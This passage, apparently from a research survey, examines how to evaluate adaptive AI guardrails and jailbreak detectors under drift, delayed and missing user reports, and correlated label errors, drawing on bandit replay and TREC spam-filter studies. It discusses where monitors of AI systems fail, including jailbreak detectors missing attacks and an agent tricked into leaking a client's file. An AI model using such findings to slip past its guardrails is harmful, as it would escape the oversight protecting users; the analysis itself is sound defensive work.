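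Replay can reverse the ranking of two learners because it discards most visits. Suppose that ten articles are available at a time and that the whole pool changes after every 10,000 visits. A simple learner quickly finds the most popular article and gets clicks from 5% of visitors. A more sophisticated learner matches articles to visitors and gets clicks from 3% of the first 1,000 visitors and 7% of the rest. In live use, the sophisticated learner averages 6.6% and ranks higher. Replay keeps only about 1,000 of the 10,000 visits, so it scores the sophisticated learner at 3% and the simple one at about 5%.

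Nicol and colleagues illustrate time acceleration with a simulation of ten articles and 20,000 visits, of which replay would keep about 2,000. Four of the articles appeal to everyone and six to particular readers. An algorithm that ignores readers' details learns quickly, while one that uses them learns slowly but does better in the end. They think time acceleration is also the most likely reason an algorithm that ignores readers' details won a public contest scored by replay on Yahoo! data.

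### Bootstrapped replay and its limits

Their remedy is to enlarge the log before replaying it. From T recorded events, the evaluator draws K × T events at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Replay then keeps about T events, which restores the intended number of learning steps. The evaluator repeats the procedure many times, averages the scores, and uses their spread to estimate the uncertainty. Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap.

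Each original event appears about K times in the enlarged log, so a learner could memorise individual visitors. To reduce this risk, Nicol and colleagues add a little random noise to the visitors' numerical details. In simulations where they knew the true click rate, bootstrapped replay needed much less data than ordinary replay to estimate it accurately.

Resampling mixes up the order of events, so the method suits only periods when little changes, and the evaluator has to divide the log into short windows. If the windows are too long, the method hides real changes, and if they are too short, the estimates become unstable. Nicol and colleagues divided their Yahoo! data into about 630 windows, each with a fixed pool of articles. The method also lacks the exact guarantee of ordinary replay. Its own mathematical guarantee applies to systems whose rule for choosing has stopped changing, not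 to systems that are still learning. On the Yahoo! data, the researchers judged accuracy against ordinary replay of more data, so this test does not show how well the method predicts live results.

Other methods waste less of the log. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes using the payoff from another random event with the same action and context at about the same time. The environment then changes at its normal speed, but each period must contain enough matching events. In *The Queue Method*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues store the payoffs for each action in a separate queue and use the next one whenever the tested system picks that action. Their method works only for systems that ignore context, so it cannot be used to test guardrails.

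### Applying the conditions to guardrails

A guardrail faces a similar problem with two actions, "allow" and "refuse". The case is the context, and afterwards someone may or may not send a report. If the replay conditions hold, each step of a live deployment has the probability

D(case) × G(decision | case, history) × F(report | case, decision)

D describes the traffic, G the guardrail, and F how people respond to the guardrail's decisions. A benchmark runs the same guardrail as the live system, so G is correct. If D, F and the update schedule are also correct, a simulated history is as probable as it would be in live use.

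A company could hardly collect a log by allowing and refusing at random, because it would let through half of all data leaks. If it could accept the harm, it might instead reverse a random 1% of the existing guardrail's decisions. But rejection sampling would then keep only about one event in 100, so to the simulated system the world would appear to change about 100 times too fast.

A benchmark's answer key avoids this difficulty because it contains the right answer whichever decision the guardrail makes. The evaluator can therefore use every case and needs no random logging to fill in missing payoffs. But the key also makes it easy to give the guardrail information it would not receive in live use. For example, if a guardrail allows an email that leaks client data, the company may never notice. The feedback F in the LiSA study is realistic only for a company that notices every error, and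 in the VEPA study by Nguyen and colleagues only for one that audits half of its guardrail's decisions.

The answer key doesn't make D realistic either. Yahoo!'s random log sampled actual visitors, whereas benchmark designers choose cases to cover particular risks. Shuffling the cases, as in the VEPA study, only makes the stream resemble independent draws from the benchmark. In the LiSA study, the learning stream can contain several versions of one situation. A correction to one version may help with the next, so the guardrail could learn faster or slower in live use than in the study, depending on how often real cases resemble each other.

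A company could get a more realistic D by having staff label a random sample of its own recent cases. It would still have to find out which errors its employees report, and the test would still assume that the guardrail's decisions don't influence later cases.

A learner's performance depends on how many corrections it receives before the right answers change. Yahoo!'s replay lowers that number by discarding events. Guardrail benchmarks can raise it if their answer keys supply more corrections than the learner would receive in deployment.

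Suppose 200 cases fall under a new company policy before it changes again. If reviewers label half of all cases, an uncontradicted VEPA rule gets the 13 supporting labels it needs after about 26 cases and can decide the remaining 174. If they label only 5%, the rule needs about 260 cases, so the policy changes before the rule takes effect. A guardrail that acts on less evidence might then do better, even if it scored lower in the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues' test with 5% of labels could not reveal this problem, because the right answers stayed the same throughout the stream.

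## Traffic and rules that change over time

The proof behind replay assumes that every case comes from one unchanging population. A guardrail's traffic rarely meets this condition for long, because companies take on new kinds of work, attackers publish new tricks and managers rewrite policies. Some of this change, called drift, is a response to the guardrail's own decisions, but much of it would happen anyway. A benchmark without dates cannot reproduce drift. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and that splitting a single snapshot cannot supply one.

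### Four kinds of drift

Drift can introduce new kinds of cases, change how often familiar cases occur, change the right answer for the same case, or bring back an earlier pattern. The insurance company's email agent could encounter all four.

| Kind of drift | Example | Do old corrections still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of case | The insurer starts to offer health cover, and a hospital asks for a patient's file | Yes, but none of them covers the hospital |
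| Changed frequencies | After a hailstorm, emails to repair firms rise tenfold | Yes |
| Changed rules | A new policy forbids emailing claim files to repair firms, which must now view them on a secure website | No, some are now wrong |
| Recurring patterns | Outside auditors ask for files every January | Yes, if the guardrail has kept last January's |

In the usual notation, x is a case and y is its correct answer. New kinds of cases, or changes in how often existing kinds appear, alter P(x), the distribution of cases. A rule change alters P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the case. Recurring patterns can involve changes in either.

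Rule changes are especially difficult for a guardrail that treats old corrections as evidence. VEPA, for example, keeps every label and checks each new rule against all of them. Suppose that 100 labels support a rule allowing claim files to be emailed to repair firms, and the company then forbids it. With VEPA's default settings, five contrary labels would deactivate the old rule. But the opposite rule would start with 100 contradictions, so by the same formula it would need roughly 1,900 supporting labels to take effect. Until then, VEPA would have no active rule for these emails, and a fallback such as a language model would have to handle them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this kind of reversal.

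The standard used for grading can also change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Pozzobon that scores from Perspective, a service that rates how toxic a text is, varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models under test. If an evaluator used such a service to produce reference labels, a guardrail could seem to get worse even though neither it nor its traffic had changed.

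Some obvious changes in traffic do little harm. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one stream of requests to a voice assistant switched from Portuguese to English, and accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. In another stream, five types of request absent from the training data began to arrive, and accuracy fell by 6.0 points.

### Shuffled and joined benchmarks

Shuffling a benchmark gives every round the same expected mix of cases. This removes trends, seasons and bursts, along with any record of when something first appeared. Suppose 2% of the cases in a 1,000-case benchmark involve one kind of attack, and the evaluator shuffles them all into ten rounds of 100. The first round then has an 88% chance of including the attack. In live use, attackers might not invent it until the ninth month. Evaluators can use a shuffled stream to compare fairly how fast guardrails learn a fixed set of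 rules, but not to test how they cope with change.

Joining several benchmarks end to end introduces artificial change. The benchmarks usually differ in format, writing style, labelling guidelines and share of harmful cases, and all of these switch at once. A guardrail could recognise the new format and refuse more often. Two teams may also have labelled similar cases differently, which would look like a policy change that no company had made. In live use, a new attack usually arrives through the same channel and in the same format as ordinary traffic. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built *Wild-Time* from dated records because they considered artificial sequences of tasks unrepresentative of natural change.

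The choice can greatly affect how useful adaptation appears. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a toxicity classifier that updates itself when its monitors detect a change. On later comments from the same source as its training data, updating raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. When the data switched to another dataset, DynaHate, updating raised the share from 71.1% to 85.2%, a gain more than four times as large. DynaHate was designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses, so the switch combined a change of source with harder cases.

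Another method is to leave one category of harm out of the traffic at first and then add it gradually. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) did this with ten categories, raising the share of each in the traffic towards a limit of 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but in the median run the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic by then. If only one case in a thousand is normally harmful, few live campaigns would reach that share, so the test doesn't show how soon the monitor would detect a small one.

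### When harmful cases are rare

A shift in how often different cases occur can greatly change what a guardrail learns, even if the cases themselves stay the same. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of harmful cases and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones.

| | Benchmark | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful cases | 500 | 100 |
| False allows | 25 | 5 |
| False refusals | 10 | 1,998 |
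| False allows as a share of all errors | 71% | 0.25% |
| Share of refusals that were right | 98% | 4.5% |

If someone reported every error, most corrections on the benchmark would push the guardrail toward refusing more, while almost all live corrections would push it toward allowing more. A method that learns well from the benchmark's corrections may therefore do badly with live ones.

The counts that LiSA gives a new rule at the start would make the problem worse. With 1,000 live cases a day, the guardrail would make about 20 false refusals a day and one false allow every 20 days. A new "allow" rule would start with about 20 supports, one for each report of a false refusal, and would pass LiSA's evidence gate immediately. On a day when someone reported a false allow, a new "refuse" rule would start with one support and about 20 contradictions, and the gate would block it.

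Random audits, as in VEPA's tests, avoid this problem but find rare harms slowly. Suppose one kind of attack accounts for a tenth of the harmful cases and reviewers label half of all cases. A VEPA rule against the attack would get the 13 supporting labels it needs after about 520 cases in the benchmark, but only after about 260,000 in live traffic.

F1 depends on the mix of cases, so it can fall without the guardrail getting worse, as it does here for "refuse", from 0.96 to 0.09. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) therefore simulates changes in the mix separately from changes in the classifier's error rates. In some of its streams, one class becomes rarer while the error rates stay fixed, and in others the error rates change.

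In practice, the error rates may also change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions. At the same threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages from real users, depending on the language model it was protecting.

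Resetting the threshold on real users' messages brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed many more attacks. With Llama-2, average detection across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, though the earlier threshold had also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless messages.

### Tests in time order

Malware researchers have measured how much the order of the data matters. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They first used ten-fold cross-validation, the usual method, which divides the apps at random into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. A classifier can therefore learn from 2016 malware before it is tested on 2014 malware. In the time-ordered test, they trained the classifiers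 on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended *TESSERACT*, repeated the comparison with 259,230 apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 to 2018.

| Study | Classifier | F1, random split | F1, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
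| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Random splits raise classifiers' scores because malware comes in families of related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data. Part of the gap between random and time-ordered results may arise simply because the time-ordered classifiers trained on only one year of apps.

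Testing in time order also changed the ranking of classifiers. Of the three that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, MaMaDroid had the highest published score but came last in their time-ordered test. DeepDrebin, a neural network, came first with an average F1 of 0.64 over 24 months, although Drebin did better in the first few months. In a later study by Kan and colleagues, Drebin did better than DeepDrebin over four test years. The ranking may therefore depend on the test period, although Kan and colleagues also used a different sample of apps and fewer features, which may have contributed to the change.

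Correct dates are not enough if the share of malicious cases is wrong. When MaMaDroid had trained on data with 90% malware, its F1 on later apps was 0.30 if 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 if 90% were. The researchers changed this share only by removing harmless apps from the test, and the classifier caught about the same proportion of malware each time. They therefore set three conditions for a realistic test:

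- All training cases are older than all test cases.
- The harmless and malicious cases in each test period come from the same dates.
- The share of malicious cases in the test is close to the share in real use.

Accuracy also falls over time outside security. Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones in six tasks. Accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.1% for satellite images, from 79.4% to 70.4% for news headlines and from 98.0% to 79.5% for school yearbook portraits. None of the 13 training methods they tested was consistently more robust than the standard one. But they included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so their results don't show how often accuracy falls over time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, which uses headlines from the same source up to 2022, counts a change of year as harmful only if an unchanged model's accuracy falls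 by at least two percentage points.

The classifiers in these comparisons did not learn during the test, so their losses show how large a problem an adaptive guardrail has to solve, but not how well it would solve it.

### A dated stream of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing an adaptive guardrail in time order. Its stream contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week, using its own decisions as labels instead of new human labels. At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, this reduced missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

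The dates of most of the jailbreaks are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the templates that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random and inserted a harmful request into each. Half the time they favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The speed of drift in the stream so depends on this model of attackers. Each template also appears about 40 times on average, which probably makes later copies easier to recognise.

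The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a separate collection of real conversations. The stream meets the condition on matching dates, but the detector could still have learned to tell the sources apart instead of recognising jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assume that the right answer for a prompt never changes and that attackers don't try to evade the detector. They expect self-training to fail if a completely new technique appears suddenly. Their result is good evidence that a detector can keep up with slow change in familiar material, but it doesn't cover changes to the rules.

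### Runs of similar labels

Restoring the order of real traffic also restores its runs of similar cases, so a program can score well by just repeating the correct answer to the previous case. If a stream alternates between 20 harmful and 20 harmless cases, this program is wrong only at each switch and scores about 95%. On a shuffled stream with equal numbers of each, it scores about 50%. If the order is random but only one case in a thousand is harmful, it scores about 99.8% because nearly every case is harmless.

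Hammoud and colleagues tried this baseline on landmark photographs and got a similar result on a stream of 39 million other photographs, where the task was to name the region in which each was taken. A program that gave the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

Their remedy, near-future accuracy, scores a model on cases that arrive some distance after those it has just learned from. They increased this distance until the program that ignored the pictures did no better than chance, which took 256 photographs in the landmark stream and 16,384 in the other. On the landmark stream, classifiers that trained only on the latest images scored about 70 points lower under the new measure. Classifiers that trained on a random sample of everything seen so far scored about the same as before and now ranked first.

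Guardrail evaluations should not discount runs completely, because bursts of near-identical attacks do occur and blocking the rest of a burst is useful. A better choice of distance is the time a correction takes to reach the running guardrail. If that takes a day, an hour-long burst will end before the guardrail can learn from it, so the score should give no credit for adapting within the burst. LiSA's daily updates include such a delay, whereas AdaptiveGuard's test updates the model after every prompt.

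### Recovery and forgetting

An average over the whole stream can hide a short but serious failure. Suppose a guardrail decides 90% of cases correctly in each of seven equal rounds, and 60% in the eighth, when a new policy takes effect. Its error rate has quadrupled, but its cumulative accuracy falls only from 90% to 86%. VEPA's main score, cumulative macro-F1, similarly obscures bad rounds. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend scoring malware classifiers separately for each month.

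An evaluator who scores each period separately can report the lowest score. In *Wild-Time*, the standard training method averaged 79.5% on later yearbook portraits but 63.1% in the worst period. Each period must be long enough to contain a reasonable number of harmful cases, or the lowest score may just be due to chance.

Time to recover is how long performance takes to return to an acceptable level after a change. It can differ greatly between systems that detect the change about equally fast. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compared several systems on product reviews in date order. The study's own controller, which chose when to adapt, had a detection time of 19 and a recovery time of 60. A system that only raised alarms had a detection time of 20 and a recovery time of 180.

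A guardrail's recovery should be judged on both missed harm and wrongly refused harmless cases, since refusing everything would stop a new attack immediately. Sandoval and Topcu accept an update only if the guardrail catches nearly as much harm as before the change and refuses hardly any more harmless cases. By this standard, updates to their correction layer repaired 79 of 100 simulated episodes within a fixed limit on labels. The other 21 would have required retraining the underlying classifier.

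Retention measures how well the current guardrail handles held-out cases from earlier periods. A test of adaptation that doesn't measure retention can miss serious damage. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with prompts resembling one attack. With Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same replacement cut detection of the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5% and also reduced detection of the targeted attack.

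After a rule change, the evaluator has to relabel or remove the old cases that the change affects. Otherwise, a guardrail can score higher on retention by following an obsolete policy. Recurring patterns allow a more direct test of retention. An evaluator could replay the insurer's January traffic, then several months of other cases, then new cases from the following January. If the guardrail makes as many errors on the auditors' requests the second time as it did the first, it has kept nothing useful from the earlier corrections.

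## Missing and late reports

Benchmark replays supply far more reports than most live systems are likely to receive. In live use, people report some kinds of error much more often than others, and their reports may take days to arrive. The delay slows learning, and the uneven reporting can also cause the guardrail to adjust in the wrong direction.

### Who reports which errors

When a guardrail wrongly refuses a request, the user has a reason to complain because the refusal holds up their work. Someone who obtains something harmful, such as an attacker who tricks an agent into sending out a client's file, usually has no reason to report it.

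With email, the imbalance often runs the other way. Recipients reading their inbox may notice and report spam that the filter let through, as *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (2006) describes, but good mail that the filter blocked is out of sight. Lynam (2009), in *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement*, therefore expects users to report missed spam more often than blocked mail. Reporting rates depend on who sees the result of each decision, so a company can't assume the rates from one product apply to another.

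A simulation can represent this with a separate reporting probability for each outcome. The company in the last row is invented.

| Setting | False allow | False refusal | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA test | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| VEPA main test | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Company that relies on complaints | 2% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose this company's guardrail makes 100 false allows and 100 false refusals. About 2 reports will then say that it was too lax and 50 that it was too strict, so 96% of the reports favour allowing more. In general, with A false allows, R false refusals and reporting probabilities r_A and r_R, this share is

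r_R × R / (r_R × R + r_A × A)

With complete reporting, the share would be 50%, which matches the actual errors.

If the company knew both probabilities, it could correct the imbalance by counting each report of a false allow 50 times and each report of a false refusal twice. But the company can't work out the probabilities from the reports alone. Two reports of false allows could mean 100 errors with 2% reported, or two errors with both reported. The corrected count would also be unstable, because one more or one fewer report of a false allow would change it by 50. And no weighting can correct for a kind of harm that nobody ever reports.

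### Reading silence as approval

Complete reporting gives a learner extra information, because it means that every unreported decision was right. In live use, silence says much less. If a share e of some group of decisions is wrong, and people report errors with probability r and never report correct decisions, then

P(wrong | no report) = e × (1 − r) / (1 − e × r)

Suppose a guardrail should have refused 30% of the emails it allows to a certain kind of recipient. If people report every error, an unreported email is certain to be fine. If they report half the errors, an unreported email still has an 18% chance of being wrong, and if they report 2%, the chance is 29.6%, almost the same as with no reporting at all. In that last case, a learner that treated silence as approval would estimate the error rate at 0.6%.

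Counting silence as support could defeat an evidence gate. Suppose an "allow" rule covers 100 cases and is wrong about 60 of them, but people report only one of the errors. If each unreported case counted as support, the rule would have 99 supports and one contradiction, and LiSA's formula would give it a confidence of 0.95. With correct labels for all 100 cases, its confidence would be 0.32, well below the 0.55 it needs. LiSA avoids the problem by counting only labels. Spam filters have not always done so. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, describe labels derived from a "report spam" button, with all unreported mail counted as good. They suspect that such labels are less accurate than the ones people give when asked directly.

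### The TREC Spam Track

The closest precedent for testing guardrails under different reporting conditions is the Spam Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts. The track ran from 2005 to 2007. According to Cormack and Kołcz, 35 participants submitted filters, and the tests used ten collections totaling 721,461 messages.

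Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes the original procedure. Software showed the filter one message at a time, and the filter classified it as spam or good mail and scored how likely it was to be spam. The software then revealed the correct answer, whether or not the filter had made an error. This simulated an ideal user who checks every message immediately and never makes a mistake.

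The track's main measure is the percentage chance that a filter gives a random spam message a lower spam score than a random good message. Zero is perfect, and guessing would give 50. A result of 0.01 means the filter puts one pair in 10,000 in the wrong order.

In 2006, the organisers added a test with delayed feedback. Each filter classified a whole batch of messages before receiving the correct labels for any of them. Batch sizes varied at random and averaged 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days' mail. Most filters did worse, though by very different amounts. On the public English collection, the score of the leading filter, OSBF-Lua, worsened from 0.054 with immediate feedback to 0.167 with delay. The score of a filter from Humboldt University Berlin and the company Strato worsened only from 0.131 to 0.142, which moved it from eleventh place to first. That filter may have relied more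 on training from before the test and less on recent corrections.

The organisers also considered withholding some answers permanently. Cormack argued in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* that this would be equivalent to using less training data. That is true if answers go missing at random, but the next year's results showed that it can be badly wrong when they do not.

### Four kinds of feedback in 2007

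The public collection for 2007 has 75,419 messages, of which 50,199 are spam. They are all the messages that reached one mail server between 8 April and 6 July 2007. Many of the server's accounts were disused or existed only to attract mail, so the traffic was not typical of an office. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, list three versions of the collection:

- **Immediate:** the filter receives the right answer after every message.
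- **Delay:** it receives answers for the first 10,000 messages and none for the other 65,419.
- **Partial:** it receives answers for the 30,388 messages to one recipient but has to classify everyone's mail.

In a fourth, "active" test, the filter could request the answers for up to 1,000 messages of its choice. *TREC 2007 Spam Track* (Cormack, 2007) set out an interim plan that also included wrong answers to simulate user error, but the final tasks left them out.

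Sculley and Wachman's *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* reports how three versions of their filter performed in all four tests.

| Feedback | Answers available | Scores of the three versions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 75,419 | 0.009 to 0.010 |
| Delay | 10,000 | 0.021 to 0.023 |
| Partial | 30,388 | 0.086 to 0.092 |
| Active | Up to 1,000 | 0.014 to 0.048 |

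The delay test's name is misleading, because each answer arrived immediately or not at all. The test measured how well a trained filter kept working without further corrections. The best filter, from the University of Waterloo, did well, scoring 0.0055 in the immediate test and 0.0086 in the delay test. According to NIST's detailed results, it blocked 0.58% of good mail and let through 0.08% of spam over the whole delay run.

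Rankings changed more in the partial feedback and active tests. NIST's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008) lists a Mitsubishi filter that ranked tenth with immediate feedback and first with partial feedback. A Waterloo filter ranked first in the immediate and delayed feedback tests but twelfth in the active test.

The partial test gave filters three times as many answers as the delay test, yet Sculley and Wachman's filters did about four times worse on it. On mail to the recipient who sent reports, they scored between 0.010 and 0.019, about as well as with complete feedback. On everyone else's mail, they scored between 1.75 and 1.94, roughly 100 times worse. What the filters learned from one person's mail did not carry over to other people's. A company whose reports all come from one department could have the same problem, and it could not detect this from the total number of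 reports. Randomly deleting half the reports in a simulation would not reproduce the problem, because the remaining reports would still cover every department.

The timing of the labels also mattered. Sculley and Wachman compared three ways of choosing 1,000 messages to label. When the filters requested labels for messages they were unsure about, they scored between 0.014 and 0.048. With labels for the first 1,000 messages, they scored 0.11, and with labels for a random 1,000 from the whole stream, about 2.9. The random sample supplied only about one label for every 75 messages, so the filters probably handled much of the early mail with little training. A company that audits a small random share of decisions could face the same slow start, and might do better to check most decisions in the first weeks and fewer later. Requesting labels for uncertain cases is efficient, but it would miss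 errors that the guardrail makes with confidence.

Learning from unlabelled mail might make up for missing reports. *Semi-supervised spam filtering* (Mojdeh and Cormack, 2008) tested this on TREC data from 2005 and 2007. Methods such as self-training, in which a filter learns from its own decisions, produced worse filters than training on the labelled mail alone. An earlier competition had found the opposite when the labelled mail came from a different source than the mail to be classified. Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector also improved greatly through self-training, so the benefit seems to depend on the data.

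None of the TREC tests made reporting depend on whether the filter had made an error, or on the kind of error. Lynam, who co-founded the track, writes that its software could be adapted to imitate users more closely, and that the hard part is finding and validating a model of how users behave. The same is true of guardrail tests. In the LiSA study, for example, the program that generates reports could easily skip 98% of false allows, but the researchers would need evidence that 98% was realistic.

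### Private mail and the CEAS live challenge

Realistic email is hard to publish for privacy reasons, so TREC's organisers also ran the submitted filters on private collections. The 2007 collection contains all 161,975 messages that one person received between December 2006 and 11 July 2007, and 95% of them are spam.

With immediate feedback, the best score was 0.0042 on private mail and 0.0055 on public mail. In the delay test, where feedback stopped after 20,000 messages, the best private score was 0.0568, more than six times worse than the best public score. Lynam concluded from the TREC results that public collections are valid research tools, because filters' results on public and private mail did not differ enough to confound the evaluation. That conclusion seems sound for immediate feedback, but public mail gave a poor estimate of how much worse filters would perform once feedback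 stopped.

The longer time without feedback may explain part of the difference. If mail arrived at a steady rate, filters went without feedback for about six months in the private test and about 11 weeks in the public test. But Voorhees's *Overview of TREC 2007* notes that longer delays did not appear to do more damage than shorter ones. The track's learning curves are cumulative, however, so they could hide a gradual decline.

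The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) moved the test to live mail. Graham-Cumming (2007), in *MIT Spam Conference 2007*, describes the plan for that year's Live Spam Challenge, in which filters would classify live messages for 24 hours. Each message would come with its full delivery information, which some spam filters need. The organisers would still simulate the user feedback, so only the message stream would be realistic.

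The 2008 challenge ran live for 72 hours, and the organisers later replayed the same messages in the laboratory, which allowed a direct comparison. Lynam reports a best score of 0.0127 live and 0.0178 in the replay. These scores are close, but none of the top five live entries was in the top five in the replay. This is weak evidence against the replay's rankings, because the entrants may have differed and the live filters could use any outside service.

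A further test in 2008 used private mail with feedback from actual users, including their delays, omissions and mistakes. The best score was 5.67, over 300 times worse than in the replay. Poor feedback is only part of the reason, because the mail also came from a different source. In addition, the users' labels served as the answer key, so a user's mistake could count as an error by the filter.

### The cost of delay

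Theory suggests that the harm from delay depends on whether the cases come from a stable population or from an opponent. This harm is measured as regret, which is how many more errors a learner makes than the best fixed rule would have made on the same cases. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems, where cases are random draws from a fixed population, but multiplies it in adversarial problems, where the sequence of cases can be anything.

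As a rough example, suppose a learner's regret without delay is √n after n cases, or 100 after 10,000 cases. If every report arrives 99 cases late and the problem is stochastic, the delay adds at most about 99, roughly the number of decisions the learner makes before the first report arrives, which brings the total to at most about 200.

In an adversarial problem, one solution is to run 100 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its report before its next turn. Each copy handles 100 cases and has a regret of √100, or 10. Together, the copies have a regret of 1,000, ten times the regret of one learner without delay.

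These figures are worst-case guarantees, so an actual guardrail may do better. But a shuffled benchmark is a stochastic problem, so testing delayed reports on one could make delay look much less harmful than it would be against attackers who keep changing their methods.

Experiments suggest that even a short delay can lower accuracy considerably. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested image classifiers that learn from a stream whose labels arrive late. On one stream of photographs, CLOC, accuracy was 20.2% without delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. The first 10 steps caused about half of the total loss, while going from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. On another stream, CGLM, a delay of 10 steps lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and longer delays added less than that.

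Part of the early loss may come from runs of similar photographs, because even a short delay makes repeating recent labels less useful. Whatever the cause, scores from a guardrail test with immediate corrections, such as AdaptiveGuard's, may drop sharply once reports take even a few hours.

When labels arrive late, accuracy also takes longer to recover from a change in the data. In a third stream, men's appearance changed in the 1970s. Without delay, accuracy dipped slightly around step 130 and soon recovered. With a delay of 100 steps, accuracy stagnated until the relevant labels arrived, around step 200.

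### Misses before a correction

Missing and late reports both increase the number of harmful cases that a guardrail lets through before an update stops them. Suppose a new attack gets past a guardrail 40 times an hour, and the guardrail needs five reports before it changes its rules, as LiSA does for an uncontradicted broad rule. Suppose also that people report 2% of the misses, each report arrives 48 hours after the miss, and the average wait for the next update is 12 hours.

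If people report 2% of misses, each hour of the attack produces 0.8 reports, so five reports take 6.25 hours. Adding the 48-hour reporting delay and the 12-hour wait for an update, the correction takes 66.25 hours, during which the attack succeeds 2,650 times. If people reported every miss immediately, five reports would take 7.5 minutes, and with the same wait for an update the attack would succeed 485 times. A simulation that assumes complete and immediate reports would underestimate the harm by a factor of more than five.

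With m misses an hour, k reports needed, reporting probability r, reporting delay d and update wait w, the expected number of misses is

k/r + m × (d + w)

The formula separates the effects of missing and late reports.

| Reporting | Misses needed for five reports | Misses during the reporting delay | Misses during the update wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, immediately | 5 | 0 | 480 | 485 |
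| 2%, immediately | 250 | 0 | 480 | 730 |
| All, 48 hours late | 5 | 1,920 | 480 | 2,405 |
| 2%, 48 hours late | 250 | 1,920 | 480 | 2,650 |

For this attack, most of the extra harm comes from the delay, so the company would gain more from faster reports than from more of them. The opposite is true of a slow attack. At 0.4 misses an hour, the guardrail would still need about 250 misses to collect five reports, which would take 26 days. There would be 274 misses in total, compared with about 10 under complete and immediate reporting, so the simulation would underestimate the harm by a factor of 28.

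The figure of 250 is an average. If people report each miss independently, the fifth report will come after about 100 to 460 misses in 90% of cases. Even a company that had estimated the reporting rate correctly could therefore have many more than 250 misses before the fifth report.

The same formula shows how selective reporting can gradually loosen a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail also wrongly refuses 40 requests an hour of some new kind, and people report half of these errors within an hour. Five reports then take 15 minutes to accumulate, and the correction takes 13.25 hours in total. The guardrail would learn to allow these requests five times as fast as it would learn to refuse the attack, even though the two errors were equally common.

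## Wrong and correlated reports

Simulations usually represent wrong reports by flipping each label independently with a fixed probability. Kim and colleagues, for example, used rates of 10% and 20%. Learners can cope with such errors fairly easily. In live use, however, people often make the same mistake for the same reason, so their wrong reports agree and look like strong evidence.

### Why independent flips are mild

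Suppose that a guardrail should refuse a share q of some kind of case, and that a simulation flips each label with probability p. The share of labels that recommend refusal is then

p + (1 − 2p) × q

When 20% of reports are wrong (p = 20%), cases that the guardrail should always refuse get 80% "refuse" labels, and cases that it should always allow get 20%. As long as p is below 50%, the majority label stays correct, and more reports make the majority clearer.

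When wrong reports are concentrated on one topic, collecting more reports can make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose that 5% of all reports are wrong, and that these all concern a topic that accounts for 6% of reports. About 83% of the labels on that topic are then wrong.

In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh tested how learners handle wrong labels by training new spam filters on the decisions of existing ones, as if those decisions were a user's labels. They expected a new filter to average out errors that were effectively random to it, but to copy errors that followed a pattern it could learn.

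| Existing filter | Spam it missed | Missed by naive Bayes trained on its decisions | Missed by logistic regression trained on its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
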